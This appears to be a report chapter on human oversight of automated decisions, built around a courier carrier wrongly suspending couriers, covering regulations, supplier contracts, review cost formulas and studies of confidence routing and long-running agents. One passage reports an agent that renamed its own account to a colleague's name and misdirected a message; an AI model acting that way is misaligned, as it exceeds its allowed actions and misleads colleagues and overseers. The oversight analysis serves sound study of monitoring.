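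The code is a voluntary way for providers of the most advanced models to show that they comply with the Act, so it does not bind the carrier. The chairs who led the drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would fall under these duties. The model supplier in the courier example might be one of them, but the four responsibilities concern large-scale harm, and the risk committee would not hear about one mistaken theft label.

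The carrier could still copy the arrangement. The head of operations would own the risk of wrongful suspensions. The compliance officer would monitor it and report to the managing director, a board member would oversee them both, and an outside auditor would visit once a year. When the head of operations wanted to turn off the confirmation step for the busy season, the compliance officer could object with no delivery figures of their own to protect.

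Gaube and colleagues divide oversight by how much of the system a person sees at once and what they can change. They distinguish at least three layers:

- **Real-time** overseers watch the system as it runs and stop, modify or override single outputs before they do harm.
- **Systemic** overseers often look at results from days or weeks together, and respond by retraining or redesigning the system, or by changing the way people work with it.
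- **Compliance** overseers step in to enforce the law and the company's contracts.

At the carrier, the dispatcher is the real-time overseer. Suppose an analyst reviews the past month's suspensions for theft and finds that dispatchers rejected 45 of the 50 in which the model had received the complaint without a photograph. No single dispatcher would have seen enough cases to be sure of the pattern. The analyst, working in the systemic layer, asks the vendor to send the photograph along with the complaint. The compliance officer works out whether the carrier now has to stop using the system and notify the authorities. People can also raise problems across layers, as when a dispatcher tells the analyst that the theft labels look wrong.

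The code gives more guidance on executives than on dispatchers, since below the executives it mentions only operational managers and teams. The three layers describe the dispatcher's work much better, but they don't guarantee that anyone independent checks it. Gaube and colleagues let one person hold several roles in their framework, so a radiologist can both use a diagnostic tool and oversee it. Most such combinations are harmless, and a carrier with thirty office staff will need them. The one to avoid is making the head of operations responsible for monitoring their own work.

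There is still little evidence for the layers. The framework grew out of a 2025 seminar, and its developers tried their template for documenting oversight on cases in hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnostics. They report that the template clarified who was responsible and exposed gaps that people might otherwise have missed. But they define effective oversight as oversight that makes harm less likely or less severe, and filling in a template can't show whether oversight has that effect.

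### Posts that the law names

A company that draws up its own matrix can also change it quietly. In a few industries, laws and regulations require companies to have certain posts.

Under the UK's Senior Managers and Certification Regime for financial firms, regulators approve each senior manager, and a written statement sets out their responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule in a manager's area, the regulator can penalise the manager personally for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it. As Reed and colleagues describe, firms must also notify the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) of breaches of the conduct rules for senior managers.

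The regime is in force, but how it applies to decisions taken by software is unsettled. Earlier FCA publications suggested that a firm could not excuse a failure by pointing to the AI's autonomy. The Mills Review, which the FCA published in 2026, leaves the question to a future reform of liability. It warns that AI-mediated decisions may affect customers without the regulator being able to find a person who was in fact responsible. This can happen even when a bank has a manager on file for every business area, if the named manager had no practical way to control the system.

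The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 would apply to a carrier that replaced its couriers' vans with driverless ones. It creates three main roles. An authorised self-driving entity is responsible for how the vehicle drives. A licensed operator oversees journeys on which nobody in the vehicle is ready to take over, and must detect and respond to problems. A user-in-charge is a person in the vehicle who must take the wheel when the system signals, but is generally not to blame for how the vehicle drove itself before that.

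In practice, companies will hold the first two roles, so a carrier with an operator's licence would still need its own matrix to assign an employee to watch the vans overnight. In June 2025, ministers planned to have the whole Act working in the second half of 2027. On that timetable, no operator would yet hold a licence under the full scheme.

The proposed US drone rule, Part 108, comes closer to naming the dispatcher. It covers flights beyond the operator's line of sight, which deliveries over any distance require. Badgi (2026), in *Beyond Line of Sight*, an analysis for the think tank CSIS, expects that the rule could make such flights routine and transform logistics. The Federal Aviation Administration's August 2025 proposal would require companies to appoint an operations supervisor, responsible for the safety and security of the whole operation, and flight coordinators, who oversee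 the flights and intervene when something goes wrong. Neither would need a pilot's certificate, because the aircraft would largely fly themselves and the company, rather than an individual pilot, would be responsible.

Both posts are still proposals, so a company recruiting flight coordinators now is working from a draft rule. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the final rule was still under federal review on 3 December 2026, with a deadline later that month.

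A British bank manager risks a personal penalty, which gives the manager a reason to ask for staff and information before accepting the job. The flight coordinator's post is valuable because the company has to put someone in the control room. A courier company would probably gain more from a staffing requirement like the flight coordinator's, since its dispatchers have little power to bargain over the terms of their job and a personal fine would mostly make the job harder to fill.

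### When the name is only a name

Companies do not reliably name a responsible person unless required to. Reed and colleagues cite a review by Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, of the first risk assessments that online platforms submitted under the Online Safety Act. Many platforms left out important information about their governance and did not clearly identify who was responsible for the assessment. A requirement to name someone would at least have exposed the gap. A named contact also helps a suspended courier who would otherwise have only a contact form.

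But a company can name a responsible person without changing anything else. If the carrier makes its head of operations "AI oversight lead" but provides no extra staff or weekly figures, it can tell an inspector who is responsible while the system goes on suspending couriers as before. Gaube and colleagues warn that this sort of oversight can create an illusion of control, and that the overseer may take the blame for faults that designers or managers caused.

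Outsiders who judge a company by its documents will have trouble noticing when a role exists only on paper. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) sets out criteria for grading AI developers' safety policies, including whether they have an executive risk officer with sufficient resources, an internal audit function and a board committee for risk. These criteria are sensible, but several depend only on whether the policy includes such a role, so a company can meet them by adding a paragraph to its policy.

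Personal responsibility may discourage a manager from looking for faults. Reed and colleagues point out that thorough monitoring produces evidence that a company knew about a fault, whereas a company that barely monitors can plausibly claim ignorance. A manager who faces a personal penalty probably has a stronger incentive to avoid monitoring than the company does. The British requirement to take reasonable steps reduces this incentive, because failing to look can itself be unreasonable. However, a regulator then has to prove what the manager should have looked at.

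On balance, naming one person for each decision still seems worthwhile. It takes almost no effort, and the problems come mainly from steps that companies omit afterwards. These omissions are fairly easy to check for. At 7.10 on an ordinary Tuesday, the carrier could have the system propose suspending a test account, with a photograph that clears the fictitious courier. The test would show whether the dispatcher on duty opens the photograph and rejects the suspension before the vans leave.

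## What partners write into supply contracts

The carrier's head of operations can put a dispatcher on the rota but can't give orders to the vendor's engineers. If the carrier wants the delivery photograph on the confirmation screen, or someone at the vendor to answer the phone at seven in the morning, it has to get the vendor to promise this in a contract. The retailer has no role under the AI Act, so its contract with the carrier is its main way to influence how the carrier suspends couriers.

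A firm passes a duty along the chain by making its supplier promise whatever the firm needs to keep its own promise. Suppose the retailer requires that a person check every suspension before it takes effect. The carrier can employ a dispatcher to do this, but it also needs software that holds each suspension until the dispatcher answers, so it makes the vendor promise to supply that software. The dispatcher's check is more useful if the vendor knows which complaints the model tends to misread, so the vendor asks the model supplier to disclose known faults and announce changes.

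Lawyers call such matching contracts back-to-back. The promises must match in effect but need not use the same wording. The retailer's clause about checking suspensions would be useless in the vendor's contract with the model supplier, because the supplier never sees suspensions and so could not check them.

### Microsoft's requirements for its suppliers

Microsoft gives suppliers around the world one list of requirements instead of negotiating the subject with each of them. Version 10, from October 2024, has eighteen items for suppliers whose services involve AI. For each one, Microsoft (2024) sets out the requirement and the evidence that the supplier must be able to show. These items bear most closely on human oversight:

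- The supplier must make a designated person or group accountable for "troubleshooting, managing, operating, overseeing, and controlling" the AI system, and must have a document describing their authority.
- It must notify Microsoft without undue delay when it discovers a failure that would harm one of the system's intended uses, even if no data has leaked.
- Its incident plan must state how long it takes to return the whole system to an earlier version (a rollback), to switch off a feature, and to release an updated model.
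- It must define acceptable error ranges for each intended use, including rates of false positives and false negatives.
- It must document the controls in the system's design that discourage automation bias.

The stated times are probably the most useful of these. A supplier that has to write down how long it takes to switch off a feature must first find out whether it can switch it off at all. The courier system's vendor might have discovered that it couldn't stop automatic suspensions without stopping job assignments too. But Microsoft sets no maximum, so a supplier can meet the requirement by writing "three days". Suppliers also define the acceptable error ranges, and whoever at Microsoft buys the service has to judge whether those ranges are good enough.

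The error ranges might have exposed the fault in the courier system. Microsoft wants them for each operational factor that affects an intended use, and it mentions input quality as one thing to manage. An obvious factor for the courier system is whether a complaint arrives with the delivery photograph. The vendor would have had to test the model on complaints without photographs to state an error range for them.

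Microsoft's glossary defines human oversight as a category that the supplier designates: human in the loop, human on the loop or human in command. The definition also covers how far a person can intervene after a failure is discovered. But no item in the AI section uses the term, so a supplier can choose a category without reporting or defending the choice, unless the separate AI terms that each supplier signs require otherwise.

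The middle category, human on the loop, is also loosely worded. Microsoft defines it as the ability to intervene during the design cycle and to monitor the system in operation. A supplier could read this as allowing the person to watch suspensions happen and only raise them at the next design meeting. A firm using these terms in its own contracts should specify what the person can stop and how quickly.

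### What version 12 changed

Version 12 of Microsoft's data protection requirements (DPR), from March 2026, has thirteen items on AI (Microsoft, 2026). The table compares it with version 10, using the list of changes in *Microsoft DPR v12* (2026), a guide by Schellman, a firm that assesses suppliers.

| Subject | Version 10 | Version 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Who answers for the AI system | Two separate items | One merged item; the document on authority remains |
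| Times for rollback and switching off features | Required | Required |
| Error ranges and controls against automation bias | Required | Required |
| Red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make the system fail) | Required, with fixes before deployment | No longer required |
| Responsible AI programme | An item of its own | No item of its own, but programme documents still serve as evidence |
| Groups of people likely to get worse results | Disclosure required | No longer required |
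| Sensitive uses | Disclosure required | No longer mentioned |
| AI practices that count as prohibited | No item | Banned in work for Microsoft |
| Three kinds of human oversight | In the glossary | In the glossary, still unused in the AI section |

At least in the Japanese edition, the merged item covers operation, oversight and risk management but no longer lists control or troubleshooting. A supplier could therefore name a compliance officer who reads monthly reports and can't switch anything off, although anyone who asks for the document on authority should be able to see this.

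Version 12 of Microsoft's DPR drops the red-teaming requirement but still requires suppliers to document their protections against well-known attacks. Sefchick (2026), in *Microsoft DPR Version 12 Updates*, interprets the change as a shift towards broader accountability for how suppliers run their systems. A simpler reading is that suppliers now have less to do. Attacking a system before release can reveal faults that nobody had thought of, and accountability documents can't replace that testing.

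The loss of the "sensitive uses" label may matter more for human oversight. Version 10 defined sensitive uses as those that could seriously affect someone's legal position or life opportunities, injure them, or threaten their human rights. Suspending couriers would have qualified. Buyers could use the label to identify which of a supplier's systems made decisions that a person ought to check, and version 12 has no replacement for it.

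Version 12 requires more proof of compliance from suppliers. Under Microsoft's *Supplier Security & Privacy Assurance (SSPA) Program Guide* (2026), every supplier certifies its own compliance each year. Suppliers of AI systems must also have an independent assessor check them against the AI section, or hold a certificate under ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI. This rule applies to "publishers", which develop or control a system they provide to Microsoft, and "deployers", which integrate, host or run one as part of a service to Microsoft. According to Schellman, the extension to both groups is new.

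Microsoft's purchasing software enforces these rules by checking that a supplier's status is green before a job goes ahead. If a supplier takes more than 90 days to self-certify, its status turns red and Microsoft can't process new orders from it under the programme. Programme staff have no authority to grant extensions. New suppliers can't start work until they have complied, according to the programme's web page, *SSPA*.

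The purchasing block predates version 12. Microsoft's *Program Guide* for version 11 already set the 90-day limit and warned that red suppliers risked losing their account in the payment system. Version 12 adds that a supplier may turn red for failing to produce evidence on request or to answer questions about an incident. Sefchick thinks Microsoft already did this in practice. The automatic check probably makes the programme much more effective, because no manager has to confront a supplier they depend on. But it mostly detects missing paperwork, so a supplier with a badly run system stays green if its documents are complete.

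Microsoft's requirements also extend a little way past its direct suppliers. A supplier that handles Microsoft's personal or confidential data through a subcontractor must tell Microsoft beforehand and bind the subcontractor in writing to terms that protect Microsoft at least as well as the supplier's own. A supplier that buys AI from another firm needs a signed agreement on data handling, confidentiality, intellectual property, liability and incident response. That list does not include human oversight, so a supplier can promise oversight to Microsoft without securing what it needs to provide it from the firm that built the system.

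### The written agreement under Article 25

Microsoft chose to demand its promises, but Article 25(4) of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with any third party that supplies an AI system, model, tool, service, component or process used in it. The agreement must specify the information, capabilities, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply with the Act. Suppliers of free and open-source tools and components, other than general-purpose models, are exempt.

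In the courier chain, this covers the vendor and the model supplier but not the vendor and the carrier, because the carrier is a deployer. The vendor must give the carrier instructions for use, but the carrier has to negotiate for a fast support line or a better screen.

The 2024 Act already required the written agreement, and this year's amendments mainly added AI models to the list of things supplied. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a note by the law firm A&O Shearman, instead lists the agreement among the provisions that emerged in the final negotiations over the amendments, but it is still right that companies need to review their supplier contracts, including those with other companies in the same group.

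The Act specifies little about what the agreement should contain. Schnurr suggests basing its terms on what each party knows. The model supplier knows when it is about to update the model, so it should announce updates without waiting for a request. The vendor knows that it sends complaints without photographs, so it has to ask how the model handles incomplete information. The supplier can publish general facts, such as the model's purpose, and share test results in confidence. An independent third party could verify secrets that the supplier won't show even to the vendor, and report the result.

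Contracts need particular care on incident reporting and on logs, the automatic records of what a system did. The vendor must investigate serious incidents and report them to the authorities, but the Act's rules on incident reporting don't oblige suppliers to help, so any such duty has to come from the Article 25 agreement. Schnurr would have suppliers also report incidents that involve the same model in other customers' systems. A vendor that rents a model over the internet typically can't see the supplier's logs. To find out later why the model labelled a complaint as theft, the vendor needs the supplier to promise access.

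In Schnurr's reading, the vendor can ask a supplier only for what it needs to meet a specific obligation under the Act, but it can ask for more about components that strongly affect the system's risks. The theft label can make a courier lose a day's work, so the vendor could ask a lot about it. Schnurr does not work out what the vendor would need for human oversight, but the Act requires that overseers can interpret the output. The vendor therefore needs to know which kinds of complaint the model misreads and whether the model can indicate when a label is doubtful.

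Standard wording would help both firms. Under the Act, the AI Office "may develop and recommend" voluntary model terms and must publish any it produces free of charge. The European Commission's text of July 2026 still describes model terms as an option, and none seem to have appeared by early December. The European Office of Cyprus' *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* lists guidelines on responsibilities along the value chain among the Commission's guidance, but Schnurr was still asking for guidance on the subject in June.

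Until then, firms can use privately drafted clauses. SCL's *EU AI Act Contractual Clauses* (2024), for example, covers suspending a system separately from terminating the contract. This is useful because a carrier that can only terminate the contract will tolerate a faulty system for longer than one that can suspend it for a week.

### Clauses for public buyers and contracts for roles

Public authorities already have a template in the European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI*. The clauses came out in March 2025, after a first draft in September 2023, according to Inside Privacy's *EU's Community of Practice Publishes Updated AI Model Contractual Clauses*. They are voluntary, and the Commission describes them as a working document that doesn't reflect its official position.

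The clause on human oversight largely repeats Article 14 of the AI Act, including the stop button. An optional paragraph refers to a blank annex for the specific measures. If the buyer leaves the annex blank, it gets only a promise to do what the Act already requires. The clauses also mention two types of oversight measures but set out only those built into the system, not the steps that the buyer's own staff should take. A city could therefore sign them without appointing anyone to use the stop button.

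Sanchez-Graells, in *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, objects that clauses based on the Act will carry its shortcomings into public contracts. The clause on human oversight is an example. One benefit of copying the Act is that the buyer can enforce the supplier's promise under the contract without waiting for a regulator.

The European Commission's clauses on checking are much stronger. The buyer may audit the supplier once a year, and again after any substantial modification. The supplier must give the auditors information, access to its premises and interviews with staff. If the audit finds faults, the buyer sets a reasonable deadline for fixing them, and a supplier that misses it is in default. The buyer pays the supplier a reasonable fee for cooperating, unless the audit shows that the supplier broke its obligations. An optional clause requires the supplier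 to help explain individual decisions to the people affected, which would have been useful to the suspended courier.

Neither the Commission nor Microsoft specifies which employee may stop the system. *Role-Level Accountability Contract*, a template from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, addresses that question by describing a contract that sets out what each person or organisation is accountable for at each stage of an AI system's life. The parties can be an employer and its employees, or the project team and the people who use the system or contribute data. CSIRO expects these contracts to save time and keep developers aware of their ethical duties, but warns that they can become complex and make staff less flexible.

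There is little evidence that the idea works. The known uses CSIRO lists are a government data-sharing template and three sets of ordinary software terms, which mostly set out what a customer may do with a product. The approach could also harm employees. If the dispatcher must sign a contract accepting accountability for wrongful suspensions, the carrier can blame the dispatcher for a screen the vendor designed. It seems safer to use the idea between firms, as an annex that pairs roles on each side. The carrier's shift supervisor would then know to call the vendor's duty engineer, and the head of operations would know who at the vendor can approve a threshold change.

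### Five clauses for the carrier and the vendor

The carrier and the vendor could combine these sources in five clauses. The figures below are illustrative, and the two firms would have to negotiate their own.

| Clause | The vendor promises to | The carrier promises to |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmation setting | Deliver the product with the setting on, record who switches it off, and switch it back on after 14 days | Let only the head of operations approve switching it off |
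| Information for the dispatcher | Show the complaint, photograph, customer's instructions and courier's history on one screen, and mark the case incomplete if anything is missing | Supply the photographs, and have a trained dispatcher on every shift |
| Halt and rollback | Provide a halt that works within a minute and leaves accounts open, restore the previous version within two hours, and answer the phone from 6.00 | Let the shift supervisor halt suspensions without asking anyone, and tell the vendor why the same day |
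| Errors and changes | Keep wrongful suspensions below 2%, report faults within 24 hours, and give 14 days' notice of changes to the model or threshold | Check a sample of suspensions every month and report the results |
| Records and suppliers | Keep the input, label and model version for each suspension for a year, hand them over within two working days, and obtain matching promises from the model supplier | Keep the dispatchers' decisions and their reasons |

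The first clause deals with the forgotten setting. The head of operations could still switch it off for a busy season but would have to renew the approval every two weeks. Once the AI Act's duties apply, the vendor may prefer to remove the option to switch it off.

The number of errors a 2% limit allows depends on whether the firms count misread complaints or wrongful suspensions. If the vendor promises that the model will misread no more than 2% of complaints, and the carrier receives 1,000 a day, up to 20 couriers a day could get an undeserved theft label. If it promises that no more than 2% of suspensions will be wrong, the limit is about one courier a day. A vendor will usually find the limit on misread complaints easier to promise, since it can test the model on old complaints without knowing what happened to the couriers.

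The monthly check also needs a large enough sample. If the carrier checks 50 suspensions and allows one error (2%), a system that gets 4% wrong would still pass about 40% of the time. With 200 cases and up to four errors allowed, it would pass only about 10% of the time. At ten minutes a case, the larger sample takes 33 hours a month instead of eight. The carrier could start with the small sample and move to the larger one if the results look suspicious.

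These clauses will achieve little if the retailer's contract discourages the carrier from acting on them. A shift supervisor will hesitate to halt suspensions during a fault if the carrier then has to pay the retailer for every late parcel. The retailer could agree to waive late fees during a halt, provided the carrier reports the halt at once. The parties negotiate separately over who pays for the harm if somebody breaks a promise.

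### Why such promises often fall short

A small firm may be unable to negotiate these terms. Microsoft's suppliers can challenge a requirement if they can show that it conflicts with local law or their contract, which mainly helps those with lawyers and a contract of their own. Suppliers also pay for the independent assessment. But uniform terms save a small supplier from having to negotiate, and it may be able to show the same ISO certificate to other customers.

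In the courier chain, the vendor faces the reverse problem, because the powerful firm is its supplier. The model supplier has thousands of customers and its own standard terms, which might rule out all high-risk uses. Article 25(4) does not exempt suppliers that do this. Schnurr would exempt them from the duty to cooperate unless they marketed their product for high-risk uses, or knew of such a use in an existing contract and accepted it. One sentence in the terms could then often be enough to avoid the duty, as it already is when a customer repurposes a system. The vendor should read those terms before it sells to its first carrier.

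Certificates are weaker evidence than they appear. Self-certification shows that an authorised employee was willing to sign, although Microsoft can ask for supporting evidence. For an independent assessment, the supplier chooses the assessor, and the letter to Microsoft must not mention any unmet requirement, so the supplier has to fix the problems first. This is a good way to get faults fixed, but Microsoft can't tell from the letter whether the supplier had two faults or forty. SC&H, the firm where Sefchick works, advertises compliance "in 60 days or less". That is enough time to write a document describing someone's authority, but it may be too short to show whether that person uses it.

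The carrier could learn more by testing the promises. The shift supervisor could use the halt on a quiet afternoon and time how long suspensions take to stop, or call the vendor's support number at six in the morning. These tests take almost no effort, and the contract should explicitly allow them so that the vendor can't treat them as misuse.

Contractual promises also become less reliable further along the chain, because a contract generally binds only the firms that sign it. If the vendor bought its complaint-reading tool from an intermediary, it would not hear about faults in the model unless the intermediary had secured the model supplier's promise to report them. Schnurr notes that Article 25(4) largely does not cover dealings further up the chain, which depend on each supplier's own contracts. Each firm can also add delay. If the model supplier, the intermediary and the vendor each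 have 24 hours to pass on a warning, the carrier may not hear of a fault until three days after its discovery, by which time the system will have proposed about 180 suspensions. A public notice from the model supplier would reach everyone at once and be easier to obtain than a special promise to each customer.

The courier has not signed any of these contracts, so the vendor's promise to show the photograph protects the courier only if the carrier insists on it. A carrier short of dispatchers may prefer not to. Many legal systems let two firms give an outsider the right to enforce a clause in their contract, but neither the carrier nor the vendor has much reason to offer couriers that right.

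## Deciding where a person must step in

Before a contract can require the carrier to have a dispatcher check suspensions, someone has to decide that suspensions are worth checking and job assignments are not. The system makes about 40,000 assignments and 60 suspensions a day, and dispatchers can closely review a few hundred decisions at most. To choose which ones to review, the carrier lists what the system decides, rates each decision by the consequences of an error, and picks a type of intervention suited to that rating.

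### Listing and rating the decisions

The list should include intermediate results. A theft label is easy to leave out because one alone has no effect on a courier, but two lock the courier's account.

| Decision | Harm if it is wrong | Can anyone undo it? | Time before it takes effect | Intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assign a job | A longer route or a late parcel | Usually, until the van leaves | Seconds | Live monitoring |
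| Label a complaint as theft | None alone, a suspension if there are two | Yes, until the score uses it | Hours | Weekly sample |
| Cancel a delivery | A customer without a heater | Only if a courier is free that day | Up to an hour | Approval for urgent goods, complaints for the rest |
| Suspend an account | Days of lost earnings | The account yes, the lost days no | A night, if the complaint came in the evening | Notice to the courier, then approval |

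Companies easily overestimate how well they can reverse an action. Reopening the courier's account takes a second, but by then other couriers have the parcels. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), notes that a change to a record may be hard to reverse if it has triggered further obligations, such as a contract or a sale. An AI agent can easily move a meeting it booked at the wrong time, but it can't take back an email it sent to a customer.

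The time available for a person to check a decision is partly a design choice. A night passed between the customer's complaint and the suspension, so a person could have checked the decision without delaying it. The vendor could have allowed for this by proposing the suspension as soon as the score fell.

### Five ways to involve a person

| Intervention | How it works | Where it fits | Main weakness |
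|---|---|---|---|
| Approval beforehand | Nothing happens until a person agrees | Serious harm that is hard to undo, with time to wait | Delays the correct decisions too |
| Delay for objections | The decision takes effect at a set hour unless somebody objects | Serious harm, where the person affected has the best evidence | Fails if nobody reads the notice |
| Live monitoring | Decisions take effect at once, and a person can halt the system | Many fast decisions that tend to go wrong together | Misses single errors |
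| Sampling afterwards | A person checks some of the finished decisions | Small or reversible harm | Too late for most of the cases it finds |
| Appeal | The person affected asks for a review | Any decision, as a backstop | Only helps people who know about it and have time to complain |

The delay for objections should probably be used more often. The courier had a photograph that would have settled the matter, and a message on Monday evening would have left all night to send it. The delay can also save work. If one of the day's 60 suspensions is wrong, and that courier and a third of the others object, dispatchers have about 21 cases to read rather than all 60. But an honest courier who goes to bed early and misses the message would lose the account, so the table also includes approval.

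If an error would be serious and permanent, and there is no time for a person to review the decision, a reviewer couldn't prevent the error and would only be blamed for it. The company should either not let the system make the decision, or have it do something harmless, such as leaving the account open, until a person is free.

### When a check is worth its cost

Approval beforehand is the most expensive option, so the carrier needs to know when it pays. On average, reviewing a decision is worthwhile if

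p·d·L > c + (1−p)·f·G

The left side is the loss review prevents. The right side is the cost of review plus the harm reviewers do by overturning correct decisions. The figures below for the carrier's suspensions are invented.

| Symbol | Meaning | Invented figure |
|---|---|---|
| p | Chance that the suspension is wrong | 2% |
| d | Chance that the dispatcher catches a wrong one | 60% |
| L | Loss from a wrongful suspension | €2,000 |
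| c | Cost of one review (ten minutes at €36 an hour) | €6 |
| f | Chance that the dispatcher overturns a correct suspension | 5% |
| G | Loss from overturning it, such as another missing parcel | €100 |

Review prevents 0.02 × 0.6 × €2,000 = €24 of loss per suspension. It costs €6 plus 0.98 × 0.05 × €100 = €4.90, or €10.90 in total. The carrier should therefore review suspensions, for a net gain of about €13 each.

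That conclusion depends heavily on how accurate the dispatchers are. Review costs more than it saves if d falls below about 27%, or if dispatchers overturn more than about 18% of correct suspensions, so telling them to reject anything doubtful is not a safe fix. The carrier should estimate d before relying on this calculation, because experiments with reviewers have found very different detection rates. It can do so by planting cases with known answers, as with the fictitious courier's test account.

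An average also hides two kinds of danger. A rare error with an enormous loss may hardly change L but could ruin the company, so it needs a separate limit. The sum also treats errors as unrelated, but a bad software update can make hundreds of decisions wrong at once. Live monitoring is better suited to that danger than having dispatchers review single cases, even if they review them well.

### When someone else bears the loss

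The €2,000 includes everyone's losses. Suppose the carrier bears only €500 of it, in refunds and late fees, while the courier loses €1,500 in earnings. For the carrier, a review prevents an average loss of only 0.02 × 0.6 × €500 = €6 and still costs €10.90. The carrier therefore saves €4.90 per suspension by skipping the review, which costs couriers an average of €18.

The manager who switched off the confirmation setting may have done this sum correctly. Better training or a clearer screen would help only if it raised d enough, and with €500 at stake, even a perfect reviewer would prevent just €10 of loss. A law or contract therefore has to set a minimum level of review for decisions that mainly hurt outsiders.

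The retailer or a court could instead shift part of the €2,000 loss to the carrier. The carrier would choose to review once it bore a little over €900, so a contract penalty of €500 for each wrongful suspension would be enough. A penalty lets the carrier use a cheaper method than review, such as better photographs. But it works only if somebody discovers the wrongful suspensions, and a courier who has just lost access to the app would find it hard to prove one. A required review is cruder but doesn't depend on the courier proving the suspension was wrongful.

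### How many cases people can read

A review can be worth doing and still not happen because there are too few reviewers. Suppose the carrier has people review 340 cancelled deliveries a day as well as the 60 suspensions. At an average of six minutes each, those 400 cases take 40 hours. A person on an eight-hour shift has perhaps 6.5 hours for cases after breaks, handovers and phone calls, so the carrier needs seven reviewers.

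If the carrier has three dispatchers, they have 19.5 hours in total, or just under three minutes per case. The carrier still formally reviews every case, and hurried reviews can still be worthwhile because they cost less. At three minutes per suspension, the cost of a review, c, falls to about €1.75, and review pays for itself if dispatchers catch at least 17% of the errors. But if hurrying also doubles the share of correct suspensions they overturn, the break-even rate rises to about 29%, higher than with ten-minute reviews.

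The carrier would do better to shorten the queue. Three people can give all 60 suspensions their full ten minutes and still properly read about a hundred of the cancellations. The other 240 or so would take effect without a check, and customers could complain. I expect some managers to avoid this arrangement because it looks worse in an audit than "100% human review", but it puts the dispatchers' time where the losses are largest.

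### Letting the model's confidence choose the cases

The software can also shorten the queue by picking out the doubtful cases. The model gives each answer a confidence score, the company sets a threshold, and only answers below it go to a person. In principle this suits the formula, because p differs from case to case. With the other invented figures unchanged, a suspension is worth reviewing whenever its chance of being wrong is above about 0.9%. However, answers with a confidence score of 99% may not be right 99% of the time.

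*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of routing on 16 AI systems that audited hospital records. Each system answered questions about 750 cases, such as whether an intensive-care patient developed kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan, and stated its confidence as a percentage. For each system, the researchers used half of the cases to find the threshold that needed the least human review. They then tested it on the other half, where the combined accuracy of system and reviewers had to be at least 76%, with a margin for chance.

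Without help, GPT-5.4 gave the right answer in 72.8% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 72.5%. But to pass the test, GPT-5.4 had to send 39.2% of cases to a person and Sonnet 5 only 29.6%, because Sonnet 5's confidence better indicated when it was wrong. Across all 16 systems, accuracy had almost no correlation with how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. A buyer who compares systems only by accuracy could pay for about a third more review.

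No clinicians took part in the test. Chatrath and colleagues instead assumed that reviewers would resolve 90% of the cases sent to them, regardless of which cases they were. But the cases a model is unsure about may be hard for people too. The researchers calculated that the arrangement with Sonnet 5 would still pass if reviewers succeeded 67.7% of the time, while the one with GPT-5.4 would need 80.5%. With a stricter target of 85%, every system had to send more than 90% of its cases to a person, which used up most of the savings.

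Confidence routing misses errors that a model makes with high confidence. Even in the half of cases where Sonnet 5 was most confident, about one in six of its answers was wrong. For GPT-5.4, the figure was about one in five. Some of Google's Gemini models stated 100% confidence in up to 73% of cases, so no threshold could separate those answers from one another. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five confidence values and could pass only if a person reviewed every case.

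The courier's case would probably have been missed as well, because "probable theft" was a reasonable reading of the complaint without the photograph. A model can be confident in its answer when nothing in the information it received shows that something important is missing. The carrier should therefore send a case to a person if the photograph is absent or if the result would be a suspension, however confident the model is. It should also check some of the other confident answers. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed teams that do this. A second model scores each answer, and experts review the low-scoring answers and a random sample of the high-scoring ones.

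### Agents that take many steps

A suspension is one decision with an obvious place for a check. An AI agent may take dozens of steps, and a person could intervene after any of them. In a study of long-running agents from November 2026, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, collect some of the few measurements of how much human attention agents get. One is the comparison of 39.2% with 29.6%, which they quote without the assumption about reviewers. The others come from Pan and colleagues, who surveyed developers between July and October 2025 about 86 systems in production or pilot use:

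- 68% of the systems ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% for fewer than five. These figures come from answers about 60 systems.
- 74% relied on people to check whether outputs were correct. Only 31 systems are behind this figure, and developers could name several methods, so it shows that human checks were common but not that they were the main safeguard.

The survey reached developers largely through the researchers' own events and networks, and Pan and colleagues warn against treating its percentages as fixed estimates of how common a practice is. Agents have also become much more capable since 2025, so companies may now let them run longer. The interviews are more informative about motives. Teams kept runs short because they valued reliability over autonomy, and some restricted agents to reading from live systems and writing reports for engineers.

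A simple argument for short runs is that the chance of an error grows with each step. If each step is right 99% of the time and errors are independent, a ten-step run has about a 10% chance of containing an error, and a 69-step run is more likely than not to contain one. Wang and colleagues give this calculation only as a baseline, because agents sometimes correct their mistakes and sometimes make more after the first.

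Counting steps is a poor way to decide when a person should intervene. In one run that Wang and colleagues describe, an agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. Of its 98 actions, only the renaming and the misdirected message changed anything outside the agent. A check every ten actions would have interrupted a person nine times, mostly to look at a waiting agent. Requiring a person's approval for every change outside the agent would have interrupted them twice, the first time before any damage.

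The timing of errors also favours early checks. Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs and found that the typical fault entered 18% of the way through, while the failure became visible much later. In 72% of the runs, evidence contradicting the error appeared before the failure, but in most of those no agent acted on it. Restoring the agent to its earlier state would have been enough in only 35 runs. In 56, the agent would have followed the same faulty plan or policy again. A person who reads the plan before the agent starts could catch some of these faults, whereas one who sees only the final result has to work backwards to find them. The evidence is limited because an AI model annotated the runs. The sample also contains no successful runs, so it can't show how often early checks would interrupt good work.

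Software for this already exists. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied an interface that lets the user edit the agent's plan, take over its browser, and check the final answer, and that requires the user's approval for any irreversible action. Redesigning the record of the agent's work helped people find errors faster but did not meaningfully improve the accuracy of their final judgments. In the formula, a better display may therefore lower c without changing d.

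### Singapore's approval checkpoints

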